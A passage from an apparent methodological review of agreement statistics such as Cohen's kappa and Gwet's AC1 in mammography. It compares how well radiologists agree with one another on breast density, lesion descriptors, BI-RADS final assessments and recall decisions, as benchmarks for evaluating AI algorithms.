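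*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a statistic such as AC1 whenever one label covers more than 60% of cases. That threshold looks too low, since kappa for Gwet's raters is still 0.63 at 60% and 0.60 at 70%. Prevalence has little effect on kappa for dense versus non-dense breasts, because the split is close to even, but it matters much more for category D and for recall.

### Why a low kappa can be correct

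When 1% of cases are positive, each of Gwet's raters calls about 11 cases in 100 positive, and about 10 of those calls are wrong. The two raters agree on fewer than 2 of their 11 positive calls, and chance alone would produce just over 1 such agreement. Their positive labels hardly distinguish one case from another, so the low kappa of 0.07 is accurate. The 82% agreement comes almost entirely from negative cases.

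Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that AC1's chance term is a probability of disagreement. Two raters who label independently and each use a label at rate π disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), which is exactly the term AC1 uses for chance agreement. As the labels become more lopsided, chance agreement rises but this term shrinks, so AC1 goes up for the same observed agreement. In one of their examples, two raters each give the same label to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

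If a radiologist recalls 5 of every 100 women screened and an algorithm recalls none, they agree on 95% of the women. Kappa is 0, but PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.95, even though the algorithm is useless.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different replacement, Bangdiwala's B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the raters' totals for each label. It has the same weakness. If one of their tables is read as recall decisions, each radiologist recalls five women, and no woman is recalled by both. Yet the B-statistic is 0.895 and AC1 is 0.89, while kappa is −0.05.

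For recall or category D, the rare label is the one that matters, so the objection to AC1 is stronger than the objection to kappa. Still, as Gwet points out, kappa doesn't measure the raters' skill alone. A study of a rare label can address both points by reporting kappa together with the agreement for each label. It can also report AC1, but AC1 values are on a different scale and can't be compared with kappas.

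### Test sets with extra rare cases

Researchers often add rare cases to a test set to have enough to study, and this changes kappa. Few of the 200 mammograms used earlier were in A or D. Suppose a researcher instead selects equal numbers from each of the radiologist's categories, and the algorithm labels the cases in each category in the same proportions as before, so that it still labels two-thirds of the radiologist's D cases as D, for example.

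| Measure | Original mix | Equal numbers in each category |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement, four categories | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Linear kappa | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Observed agreement, D against the rest | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Kappa, D against the rest | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The algorithm is the same in both columns. On the enriched set it matches the radiologist less often, yet every kappa is higher because categories A and D are no longer rare, which lowers chance agreement. Weighted kappas also rise because random labelling would produce more disagreements of two or three steps. If a developer tests on equal numbers from each category and compares the result with a published kappa from ordinary screening, the developer's kappa could be 0.07 or 0.08 higher because of the case mix alone.

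Sets of biopsied lesions differ from screening even more. Qiu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) tested breast ultrasound software on 292 lesions with a pathology result (*Prospective assessment of breast lesions AI classification model*). Of these, 42% were malignant, and the original radiologists had put 80% in category 4A or higher. Most screening examinations end in category 1 or 2, so the kappas from this set don't apply to screening.

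If the algorithm and the radiologists label the same enriched set, the enrichment affects both sets of kappas, and comparing them is still reasonable. However, the values don't apply to screening. A researcher who has the full table of counts can estimate a screening value by running the calculation above in reverse, weighting each category by how common it is in screening.

### Verbal scales and pass marks

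J. R. Landis and G. G. Koch published the best-known scale for interpreting kappa in 1977. They called a kappa of 0 or less "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but offered them as a useful guide.

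Other researchers use different cutoffs. Fleiss called values above 0.75 "excellent", 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good" and lower values "poor". Qiu and colleagues call 0.40 to 0.59 "weak", 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate", and 0.80 to 0.90 "strong". Guidelines from Moscow's health care department, *Clinical acceptance of software based on artificial intelligence technologies (radiology)* (Morozov, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues, 2019), set pass marks for software. Software with a kappa below 0.6 is "unsuitable", between 0.61 and 0.8 it needs revision, and only at 0.81 or above can it go on to clinical validation.

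| Kappa from the examples | Landis and Koch | Fleiss | Qiu and colleagues | Morozov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (recall, skewed set) | Fair | Poor | No label this low | Unsuitable |
| 0.62 (density, unweighted) | Substantial | Fair to good | Moderate | Revision required |
| 0.80 (density, quadratic weights) | Substantial | Excellent | Strong | Revision required |

The kappas of 0.62 and 0.80 come from the same labels on the same 200 mammograms. Using a different statistic can also change how agreement is described. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial". Vach and Gerke argue that researchers shouldn't apply that scale to AC1, because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa.

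Morozov and colleagues use the same pass marks for kappa as for sensitivity, specificity and several other measures, which produces contradictory verdicts. Suppose an algorithm detects 90% of diseased cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones, so it passes on both sensitivity and specificity. Its kappa against the true diagnosis would be 0.80 if half the test cases were diseased, 0.59 if 10% were, and 0.14 if 1% were. Under the guidelines, the share of abnormal cases in the test set should also match the share in the population. For a rare disease, the same software would therefore be admissible on sensitivity and specificity but unsuitable on kappa. Kappa is the basic measure only for language-processing software in these guidelines, but testers may combine measures for other tasks.

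None of these cut-offs is based on patient outcomes. Two radiologists who recall women at the same rate and have a kappa of 0.70 will make different decisions for 150 women in every 1,000 if each recalls half the women, but for only about 29 if each recalls 5%. The harm also depends on whether a disagreement leads to an unnecessary appointment or a missed cancer, which kappa doesn't measure. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) similarly write that an agreement estimate is not directly connected to clinical usefulness, and that a level of agreement sufficient in one setting may not be in another.

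James cites a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks obtained by repeating the labelling. For mammograms, a natural benchmark is how well radiologists agree with each other on the same images. This avoids an arbitrary scale, but it works only if the algorithm–radiologist and radiologist–radiologist kappas are comparable.

### Before comparing two kappas

Two kappas are comparable only when they use the same categories and weights, and the same images or at least images with a similar mix of labels. If the categories or weights differ, a researcher with the full agreement tables can often recalculate both kappas using the same ones. If the images differ, reweighting can correct for the mix of labels but not for one set having harder images within a category.

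An algorithm and a radiologist can use the labels at different rates even on the same images, so each kappa has its own chance-agreement term. A reader can use the row and column totals of the full tables to check whether a gap between the two kappas comes from the observed agreement or from the chance correction.

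## How well radiologists agree on breast density

When radiologists grade the same mammograms, the average unweighted kappa between pairs of them is usually between 0.45 and 0.70 for the four density categories and between 0.70 and 0.80 for dense versus non-dense. Individual studies have reported four-category averages from 0.46 to 0.93. Much of that spread comes from the choice of kappa weights, the readers' training and the mix of cases, so benchmarking an algorithm against the wrong published figure can make it look far better or worse than it is.

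### Many readers, one set of mammograms

In an experiment published in 2005, 12 radiologists who specialised in breast imaging graded the same 100 digitised mammograms for density. The average kappa between pairs of radiologists was 0.54 for four density categories and 0.71 for two (dense and non-dense). Across the 66 pairs, the four-category kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.77. A study using only two of these radiologists could therefore have found anything from almost no agreement to substantial agreement.

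Gard, Aiello Bowles and colleagues (2015), in *Misclassification of Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) mammographic density*, found nearly the same agreement with more readers and more cases. Nineteen radiologists from one health system graded 341 screening mammograms in 2001 and 2002, using the third edition of BI-RADS. On average, two radiologists chose the same category for 65% of the mammograms. The mean kappa was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.55), and kappas for individual pairs ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. One experienced radiologist had kappas of only 0.02 to 0.19 with the other readers. Without that radiologist, the mean rose to 0.50, but the lowest kappa for any pair was still 0.07.

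The radiologists also used the categories at very different rates, which limits how high kappa can be, however carefully they read the mammograms. Individual radiologists put between 31% and 90% of mammograms in category C.

Most of the 19 radiologists called 145 of the mammograms non-dense, but for 83% of those, at least one radiologist disagreed and called the breasts dense. This figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because it rises with the number of readers. If each of 19 radiologists independently called a non-dense breast dense only 9% of the time, at least one of them would still do so for 83% of such breasts. A woman's mammogram normally gets one reading, so agreement between pairs of radiologists is a better guide to how reliable her result is.

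Pairwise agreement looks fairly stable. In *Accuracy of assigned BI-RADS breast density category definitions*, three radiologists independently graded 200 consecutive negative mammograms. All three agreed on 98, and exactly two agreed on the other 102. Average pairwise agreement was therefore 66%, compared with 65% in the larger group.

### Which categories cause the trouble

Priscilla Slanetz, a radiologist in Boston, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that her colleagues usually agree at the extremes and vary a lot in the middle. The 2005 experiment supports her point about the middle, with a kappa of 0.25 for category B and 0.28 for category C. Readers can depart from B or C to a category on either side, while A and D have only one neighbour each.

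It is less certain that radiologists agree most on the extreme categories, A and D. In *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density*, three of seven radiologists graded each of ten groups of 200 patients. The median Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 for A, 0.28 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.34 for D, so agreement was highest for C and only slightly higher for D than for B. In the study by Gard and colleagues, the majority rating of the 19 radiologists was B for 55% of the mammograms that the clinic had labelled A, and C for almost 40% of those labelled D.

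Radiologists very rarely mistake a fatty breast for an extremely dense one (category D), but they disagree about where D begins. Because so few women are in D, this disagreement noticeably lowers kappa.

### One set of labels, four kappas

In *Inter-observer agreement according to three methods of evaluating mammographic density* (Winkel, von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues, 2015), a senior breast radiologist and a radiology resident graded mammograms from 384 Danish women using the fourth edition of BI-RADS. They chose the same category for 77% of the women. Unweighted kappa was 0.68, and the intraclass correlation, which is equivalent to quadratic kappa, was 0.89.

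van der Waal, den Heeten and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software*, had three experienced screening radiologists grade 992 Dutch mammograms with the fifth edition. They reported only quadratic kappas, which were 0.80 to 0.84 for the three pairs. They also published how often each pair agreed and how many women each radiologist put in each category, and those counts are enough to work out the other versions.

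| Kappa between readers | Danish mammograms (one pair) | Dutch mammograms (average of three pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Four categories, unweighted | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Four categories, linear weights | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Four categories, quadratic weights | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dense against non-dense | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The linear figure for the Dutch mammograms assumes that the few disagreements of more than one category were all of exactly two categories. Kappa rises by about 0.2 over the first three rows, although the labels are the same. An algorithm with a quadratic kappa of 0.82 against one radiologist would only match the Dutch readers, though it would appear to beat the Danish readers' 0.68.

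The Danish pair also had higher values than the Dutch readers for all three four-category kappas, but a lower kappa for dense versus non-dense. The two Danish readers disagreed on 87 women, and the senior radiologist chose the higher category for 85 of them. The senior radiologist called 40% of the women dense and the resident 28%. With rates that far apart, their dense/non-dense kappa could not have exceeded 0.74, and it was 0.73. They seem to have ranked the breasts in nearly the same order but used different cutoffs.

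Case mix explains part of the higher Danish agreement on four categories. Both Danish readers put more than a third of the women in category A (fatty breasts), where they agreed most often. The Dutch readers put 18% in A by majority, and the clinics that supplied the 341 mammograms for the 19 radiologists had put only 6% there. A set with few A cases consists mostly of B and C cases, which are harder to agree on.

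van der Waal and colleagues also compared each radiologist with the panel majority, and those quadratic kappas were higher again, at 0.89 to 0.93. Each radiologist's own vote had helped to decide the majority, so these are not reader–reader kappas and should not stand in for them.

### Training together

The highest credible agreement comes from readers who have trained together. In *Assessment of Interradiologist Agreement Regarding Mammographic Breast Density Classification* (Ekpo, Ujong and colleagues, 2016), five radiologists from one institution graded 1,000 cases soon after retraining together on the fifth edition of BI-RADS. Their overall weighted kappa was 0.79 for the four density categories, with pairs ranging from 0.76 to 0.87. For dense versus non-dense, the overall kappa was 0.88, with pairs ranging from 0.85 to 0.91.

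The second figure is easier to compare with other studies, because weighting doesn't affect kappa when there are only two categories. The two-category kappa was 0.71 for the 12 specialists of 2005, 0.73 for the Danish pair and 0.79 for the Dutch readers. Joint retraining may therefore raise kappa by around 0.1. But none of these groups was randomised to training, and they graded different women, so the true effect could be smaller.

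The Dutch readers also had some preparation. They scored 250 mammograms, met to discuss the ACR's guidance and the cases on which they had differed, and scored all the mammograms again several weeks later. The researchers say the meeting improved agreement, and they left the earlier scores out of the main analysis. The published Dutch kappas therefore describe radiologists who had already settled some of their differences.

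Sharing an employer improves agreement much less. The 19 radiologists all worked for one health system and had used BI-RADS since its inception, but they had no special training for the study, and their average agreement was the lowest of any group here.

*The implications of increased mammographic breast density for breast screening in Jordan* (Al-Mousa, Alakhras and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest agreement, a kappa of 0.93 among three specialists who graded 659 mammograms. Each had more than ten years' experience. If that kappa is unweighted, each pair must have chosen the same category for about 96% of the women. The most consistent of the 19 radiologists matched their own earlier labels only 95% of the time. Whatever the reason for such high agreement, 0.93 would be a poor benchmark for an algorithm tested against other radiologists.

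The effect of experience is less certain. Among the 19 radiologists, those with at least ten years of reading mammograms had a mean kappa of 0.52 with one another, and those with less experience had 0.36, but the confidence interval for the difference (−0.06 to 0.40) included zero. Murphy's *Subjectivity remains a challenge among radiologists using BI-RADS 5 for breast density* describes a study in which radiologists with one to five years' experience were no more or less subjective than those with 20 to 30 years'.

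### When the definitions changed

*Effects of Changes in BI-RADS Density Assessment Guidelines (Fourth Versus Fifth Edition)* (2016) tested whether radiologists agree less under the fifth edition, which dropped the percentages. Five radiologists graded 104 examinations four times, twice under each edition. Kappa between readers fell from 0.65 under the fourth edition to 0.57 under the fifth. Readers' agreement with themselves, measured with weighted kappa, fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

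The study that Murphy describes found no such drop. Six experienced radiologists graded 200 screening mammograms under the fourth edition in 2016 and the same 200 under the fifth in 2019. Kappa was 0.71 under the fourth edition and 0.73 under the fifth. Practice may explain why the two studies differ, since these radiologists had several years to get used to the new wording and the first group probably had less. Both groups graded more breasts as dense under the fifth edition, and this finding is more dependable. An algorithm trained on fourth-edition labels will probably call fewer breasts dense than radiologists who use the fifth.

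None of these readers used BI-RADS v2025, but it left the density categories almost unchanged, so fifth-edition studies are the nearest guide for now.

### The same radiologist twice

Intra-reader agreement shows how much of the disagreement among radiologists comes from inconsistency and how much from different standards. On four categories, the 12 specialists had an average kappa of 0.71 with themselves and 0.54 with one another. For the 19 radiologists, who graded the mammograms again six months later, the figures were 0.69 and 0.46. Both groups agreed with themselves noticeably more than with one another, which suggests that each radiologist has a fairly settled idea of where the boundaries between categories lie.

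Radiologists also varied in how well they agreed with their own earlier labels, with kappa ranging from 0.32 to 0.88 among the 12 and from 0.50 to 0.81 among the 19. In the second group, those with ten or more years' experience were more consistent than those with less (0.72 against 0.62), and this time the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

A radiologist can have a high weighted kappa and still often change category on a second reading. The three Dutch radiologists each scored 250 mammograms twice, with quadratic kappas of 0.87, 0.85 and 0.82. They chose the same category both times for 78%, 85% and 63% of the mammograms, respectively. The second radiologist repeated more scores exactly than the first but had a lower kappa because they seldom used A or D. This reduced the weighted disagreement expected by chance, so each actual disagreement lowered kappa more.

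In principle, a radiologist who rereads a mammogram soon afterwards should agree with themselves more, because they may remember it and will probably apply the same standard as before. Watanabe, Retson and colleagues (2023), in *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability*, mixed 100 repeats into the same reading session. Their seven American radiologists agreed with their own earlier readings at a linear kappa of 0.83 on four categories and 0.89 on dense against non-dense. The five retrained radiologists waited a month and reached weighted kappas of 0.86 to 0.89 on four categories and 0.89 to 0.94 on two. These studies can't isolate the effect of the delay, because their kappa weights and training also differed. But repeats within one session cannot capture drift from month to month, so a study that claims to measure a reader's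 consistency should leave time for some drift.

### What happens in routine practice

All of these radiologists knew they were taking part in a study. The best evidence from ordinary clinics comes from 216,783 screening mammograms that 83 radiologists read at 30 American facilities between 2011 and 2013. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that individual radiologists called between 6.3% and 84.5% of mammograms dense. Among women whose next mammogram was read by a different radiologist, 17.2% switched between dense and non-dense. AuntMinnie's *Breast density assessments can be unreliable* reports a review of 24 studies in which this figure was as high as 22%.

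Unlike in a kappa study, where several radiologists grade the same images, each radiologist here read images of different women, so some of the spread could reflect differences between the patients. Adjusting for age, race and body mass index made little difference. The middle half of the radiologists spanned 22.0 percentage points in how often they used "dense" before adjustment and 20.9 after.

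The 17.2% also includes women whose category really had changed, because the second mammogram was taken 1.2 years later on average and density tends to fall with age. Among women who had the same radiologist both times, 10.0% switched category, so changing the radiologist added about seven percentage points. Radiologists in a clinic can also often look up the previous report, which would make the two labels more alike than two independent readings.

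Differences in how often radiologists call breasts dense limit how high their kappa can be. A quarter of the 83 radiologists called fewer than 28.9% of their mammograms dense, and another quarter called at least 50.9% dense. If two radiologists graded the same women and called 28.9% and 50.9% of them dense, their kappa could not exceed 0.56, even if they ranked the women's breasts in the same order of density. For the radiologists with the lowest and highest rates, the limit would be 0.02.

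The researchers published full tables of the first category against the second, and these are enough to calculate a rough kappa.

| Two consecutive examinations | Read by different radiologists (34,271 women) | Read by the same radiologist (11,042 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Same category both times | 67% | 80% |
| Unweighted kappa, four categories | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Kappa, dense against non-dense | 0.63 | 0.78 |
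| Kappa, D against the rest | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The four-category kappas are close to the 0.46 and 0.69 found for the 19 radiologists in the reading-room experiment. The row for D shows that radiologists often disagree on that label. Of the 2,022 women in the first column whom the first radiologist put in D, the second radiologist put only 873 (43%) in D.

### Recent studies

Newer reader studies fall within the same limits. In a study by Watanabe and colleagues, seven radiologists graded 928 pairs of views, each pair showing one breast. Their agreement with one another reached a linear kappa of 0.70, and 0.77 when grades were reduced to dense or non-dense. When they read the images again with an algorithm's grade on the screen, the figures rose to 0.88 and 0.96. These assisted readings can't serve as a benchmark, because readers who accept the same suggestions will agree with each other and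 with the algorithm.

In a more recent experiment, 25 American radiologists graded 240 examinations, 90 of them from women with cancer, and their Fleiss' kappa without assistance was 0.50. In *Beyond Cancer Detection* (2025), five expert radiologists graded 213 contrast-enhanced mammograms, taken after the patient was injected with a dye. Their kappa was 0.68 (0.63 to 0.73), and it was higher for non-dense breasts (0.74) than for dense ones (0.62). Very small studies add little information. In *Exploring MRI and Mammography Lesion Features for Breast Cancer Detection*, the density kappa was 0.37, with a confidence interval of −0.08 to 0.82.

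*Concordance between automated/semi-automated measurement and manual assessment of mammographic breast density* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies that compared density software with radiologists. Most used kappa, but some weighted it linearly and others quadratically, some used four categories and others two, and some gave no confidence interval.

### The range to expect

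The table shows the kappas to expect when experienced radiologists read mammograms unaided, if the mammograms come from something like a screening population. The values come from studies whose kappa weights are known and from recalculations using their published counts.

These ranges can be used to check whether a study's reader–reader kappa is plausible, but they can't replace one measured on the same images that the algorithm graded. If the kappa between a study's own radiologists is well below the range, one reader may have an unusual threshold, or the set may contain few clear cases. A kappa well above the range is probably due to joint training, extra A and D cases in the set, or readers seeing each other's labels or an algorithm's.

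| Labels and version of kappa | Between different readers | Same reader, repeated | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories, unweighted | 0.45 to 0.70 | About 0.70 | Gard and colleagues; Winkel and colleagues |
| Four categories, linear weights | 0.65 to 0.80 | About 0.83 | Watanabe and colleagues; recalculated Danish and Dutch counts |
| Four categories, quadratic weights | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.87 | van der Waal and colleagues; Winkel and colleagues |
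| Dense against non-dense, little or no joint training | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.90 | The 2005 experiment; Watanabe and colleagues |
| Dense against non-dense, after retraining together | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.89 to 0.94 | Ekpo and colleagues |

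## How well radiologists agree on lesions and final assessments

Radiologists' agreement on lesions varies much more from label to label than their agreement on density does. Readers looking at the same suspicious mammograms reach a kappa of about 0.82 on whether calcifications are present, but less than 0.30 on some fainter findings. When radiologists describe a lesion or choose a final assessment, kappa is usually between 0.30 and 0.60.

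Most of the figures for lesions come from four reader studies. Berg, Campassi, Langenberg and colleagues (2000) asked five experienced mammographers, none specially trained in BI-RADS, to read 103 screening mammograms, 86 of which included additional diagnostic images. In *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (Lazarus, Mainiero and colleagues, 2006), five radiologists described 94 biopsied lesions using the fourth edition of BI-RADS. In *Inter-reader Variability in the Use of BI-RADS Descriptors for Suspicious Findings* (Lee, Wisner and colleagues, 2017), ten academic radiologists from five centres read 250 cases originally assessed as category 4 or 5.

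The newest study, *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* (Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues, 2024), uses contrast-enhanced mammography. This technique combines a low-energy image, which looks like an ordinary mammogram, with a high-energy one to show where an injected dye has collected. Three radiologists from different institutions labeled 462 lesions imaged this way. The table gives their results for the low-energy images only. A dash means the study has no comparable figure.

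| Label | Berg and colleagues | Lazarus and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Zarcaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications present | – | – | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Mass present | – | – | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Type of lesion | 0.75 | – | – | 0.65 |
| Architectural distortion | – | – | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Asymmetry | – | – | 0.09 (one view), 0.21 (two views) | 0.53 |
| Mass shape | 0.28 | 0.48 | – | – |
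| Mass margin | 0.40 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Mass density | 0.40 | 0.18 | – | – |
| Calcification form | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 | – |
| Calcification distribution | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | – |
| Final assessment | 0.37 | 0.28 | – | 0.42 |

### Seeing a lesion and describing it

Calcifications are small, bright and sharply defined. This probably explains why two groups of readers reached the same kappa for them, despite working seven years apart on different kinds of examination. Distortions and asymmetries are harder to separate from normal tissue that overlaps them on the image.

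Asymmetries also have awkward definitions. A patch of tissue seen on one view is an "asymmetry". If it is seen on both views, it is a "focal asymmetry", or a mass if its edges bulge outward. Two radiologists can notice the same patch and give it different names. Zarcaro and colleagues used a single label for all asymmetries, which may partly explain why their kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.09 and 0.21 for the ten academic radiologists.

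Zarcaro and colleagues attribute their higher agreement on distortion to better images and more experienced readers. They also told the readers which quadrant of the breast to look at, which must help with a faint finding. Kappa for a distortion or a one-view asymmetry may be low partly because few lesions get those labels. In an extreme case, only two of the three readers used "multiple regions", a term for how the dye spreads. They used it on two different lesions, and its kappa was 0.

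The published confidence intervals for the ten academic radiologists are narrow, about 0.02 either side of kappa for each type of finding. The usual formula for testing whether kappa is zero gives this width for ten readers and 250 cases. It treats all 45 pairs of readers as independent evidence, although every pair read the same mammograms, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Readers agree less on how to describe a finding than on whether it is present. In the table, kappas for descriptions of masses range from 0.18 to 0.48, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 for whether a mass is present. Readers only name a margin after deciding that a lesion is a mass, so a kappa for margins normally leaves out lesions that readers disagreed about calling a mass.

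For calcifications, all three studies that measured both form and distribution found lower agreement on form. This is a problem for predicting cancer from descriptors, because form provides much of the information about risk. Fine linear branching calcifications are the most likely to be malignant, and round ones are the least likely.

The kappa for a given descriptor also differs between imaging methods. The five radiologists in the study by Lazarus and colleagues agreed better on the shape of a lesion on ultrasound (0.66) than on the shape of a mass on a mammogram (0.48). They agreed slightly less well on margins on ultrasound (0.40) than on mammograms (0.48).

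### Final assessments

The final assessment determines what happens to the woman next, and its kappa is often lower than the kappas for the findings behind it. Lazarus and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.28 for the final assessment, and Berg and colleagues reported 0.37. The highest figures come from San Francisco, where two radiologists independently read 2,616 screening examinations from 1985 to 1995. Their kappa for five assessment categories was 0.46 for women with cancer and 0.56 for women without it.

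Some of this variation comes from the number of categories. The fourth edition split category 4 into 4A, 4B and 4C, and unweighted kappa treats 4A versus 4B as a full disagreement. In an Italian experiment, 12 breast radiologists with little experience of BI-RADS each read 50 lesions twice. Nine of them had a kappa above 0.60 with their own earlier readings when there were four categories, but only six did when category 4 was split into three.

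An experiment in Barcelona showed that merging categories has the opposite effect. Twenty-one radiologists read 100 screening mammograms, 13 of them from women with cancer, and assigned each to one of six categories (0 to 5).

| Version of kappa (Barcelona) | Between different readers | Same reader, six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Six categories, unweighted | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Six categories, quadratic weights | 0.58 | 0.72 |
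| Recall or no recall | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The most common disagreement was between categories 1 and 2, which both mean a normal result. This lowers the six-category kappa but makes no difference to the woman. More seriously, when the researchers compared every possible pair of radiologists on the 13 women with cancer, the two made different recall decisions in 23% of comparisons. In 3%, one radiologist saw nothing worrying and the other chose category 4 or 5.

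Berg and colleagues also compared management decisions, grouping the categories that call for more images or a biopsy straight away (0, 4 and 5) against the rest. All five radiologists made the same choice for only 47 of 86 lesions (55%). As with the 19 density readers, counting only unanimous cases makes the disagreement look worse than it is. If five readers each independently departed from the usual answer on 11% of lesions, all five would agree on about 56%, but any two would agree on about 80%.

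Category 3, "probably benign", seems to be the least reliable category. AuntMinnie's *One-day BI-RADS course improves feature analysis in breast imaging* (2002) reports agreement among three experienced breast imagers who assessed 54 lesions for a training course. Kappa was 0.51 for category 2 and 0.50 for categories 4 and 5, but 0.04 for category 3. The 0.04 is very uncertain because there were so few lesions, but a much larger set of readings also supports the finding that category 3 is the least reliable.

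In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (2022), readers assessed breasts that an expert had also assessed. When the expert chose category 3, the readers chose it in only 26% of readings; they chose 1 or 2 in 63% and 4 or 5 in 11%. Across all breasts, their quadratic kappa with the expert was 0.53 for three groups of categories (1–2, 3 and 4–5). The published counts give an unweighted kappa of 0.39. With an algorithm's help, the readers' quadratic kappa rose to 0.61, so a benchmark for final assessments, like one for density, has to come from unaided readings.

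### Recall in a national screening programme

In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 401,682 women screened between 2012 and 2014. The 192 readers did not know each other's decisions. The table adds the agreement on the recall label alone, calculated from the paper's counts. Women "with cancer" include those diagnosed before or at their next screening.

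| Group of women | Observed agreement | Agreement on recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening, all women | 93.6% | 65% | 0.62 |
| Later screening, all women | 97.2% | 63% | 0.62 |
| First screening, with cancer | 89.8% | 91% | 0.79 |
| First screening, without cancer | 93.6% | 62% | 0.59 |
| Later screening, with cancer | 90.2% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Later screening, without cancer | 97.4% | 55% | 0.53 |

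The published kappa in the last row is 0.51, but the printed number of women recalled by both readers doesn't match the row and column totals. The corrected count gives 0.53.

Cohen's kappa gives a fair picture of how consistently two readers recall the same women, which is what most people want to know about recall. Quinn and colleagues, however, conclude that it is unsuitable for screening. They found that observed agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC were all higher at later screenings, when readers could look at earlier mammograms, but kappa did not change. Readers recalled about 4% of women at later screenings, compared with about 9% at first screenings, and this drop alone raises observed agreement. They agreed no better than before on the women they did recall.

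The comparison by cancer status is harder to interpret. Kappa was higher for women with cancer, which Quinn and colleagues attribute to the label mix, because readers recalled about half of these women and very few of the others. The mix does affect kappa, but when one reader recalled a woman with cancer, the other usually did too, whereas they often recalled different women among those without cancer.

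In San Francisco, by contrast, kappa was lower when cancer was present. Those radiologists were choosing among five categories, so they could agree that a cancer looked suspicious but disagree on whether to assign it category 4 or 5, a difference that a recall decision would not show.

Neither result can be used as a recall benchmark for other sets of mammograms. Quinn and colleagues cite a Korean study of 1,000 mammograms, 12 of them showing cancer, in which readers agreed on 88.7% of recall decisions but their kappa was only 0.27.

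### Low agreement with useful labels

Final assessments can be very informative about cancer even when radiologists often disagree on them. Lazarus and colleagues pooled five radiologists' assessments and checked them against the biopsies. Cancer was present in 6% of the lesions labelled 4A, 15% of those labelled 4B, 53% of those labelled 4C and 91% of those in category 5. Yet the radiologists' kappa for the final assessment was only 0.28, the lowest of the three studies in the table that measured it. Many of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring categories, and the cancer rate still rose with each category.

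Zarcaro and colleagues make the stronger claim that low agreement on the final assessment (a kappa of 0.36 once the readers had seen the dye images) did not affect diagnostic performance. This is true of sensitivity, which was between 88% and 91% for the three readers, but specificity ranged from 52% to 80%. Of the 302 benign lesions, one reader would have sent about 145 for biopsy and another about 60.

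### What raises agreement

A pooled analysis published in 2010 looked for study features associated with higher kappas. It included ten eligible studies from 1993 to 2009, which reported 88 kappas for mammograms labelled with BI-RADS. The researchers used a multilevel model to account for kappas from the same study tending to be alike. Their best model had three predictors: whether the readers had BI-RADS training, whether they saw two views of the breast instead of one, and which kind of label they used. Kappas were higher for descriptions of masses than for descriptions of calcifications or final assessments.

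The 0.82 above is for noticing calcifications, so it doesn't conflict with this result. The evidence on training is weaker than 88 kappas suggests. The readers in a study were usually either all trained or all untrained, so the comparison rests on ten studies at most. Many studies from those years were also small. In one from 1996, five radiologists described 60 abnormal mammograms.

In *Does Training in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) Improve...*, Bassett, Lewis and colleagues (2002) had 23 practising physicians label 54 lesions before and after a day of lectures, and measured how well their labels agreed with the consensus of three experienced imagers.

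| Label | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Final assessment | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Calcification form | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Mass margins and asymmetries | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Agreement on calcification distribution didn't improve. Eleven of the physicians retook the test two to three months later and had kept most of their gains.

These gains may be somewhat overestimated, since the course had no control group and the physicians saw the same lesions again on the same day. The lesions were also chosen as pure examples of each descriptor, so agreement on ordinary cases could be lower. Agreement also seems to have a ceiling, since the three experts had a kappa of only 0.44 with one another on calcification form.

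After the course, the physicians recommended biopsy for 88% of the malignant lesions, up from 73%, and for 51% of the benign ones, up from 43%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers separate malignant from benign lesions across all thresholds, did not change. The course seems to have made the physicians more willing to recommend biopsy, and brought their thresholds closer to the experts', without making them better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

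Experience alone may do little. Among the ten academic radiologists, those with ten or more years in practice agreed no better than the others.

### A benchmark for each label

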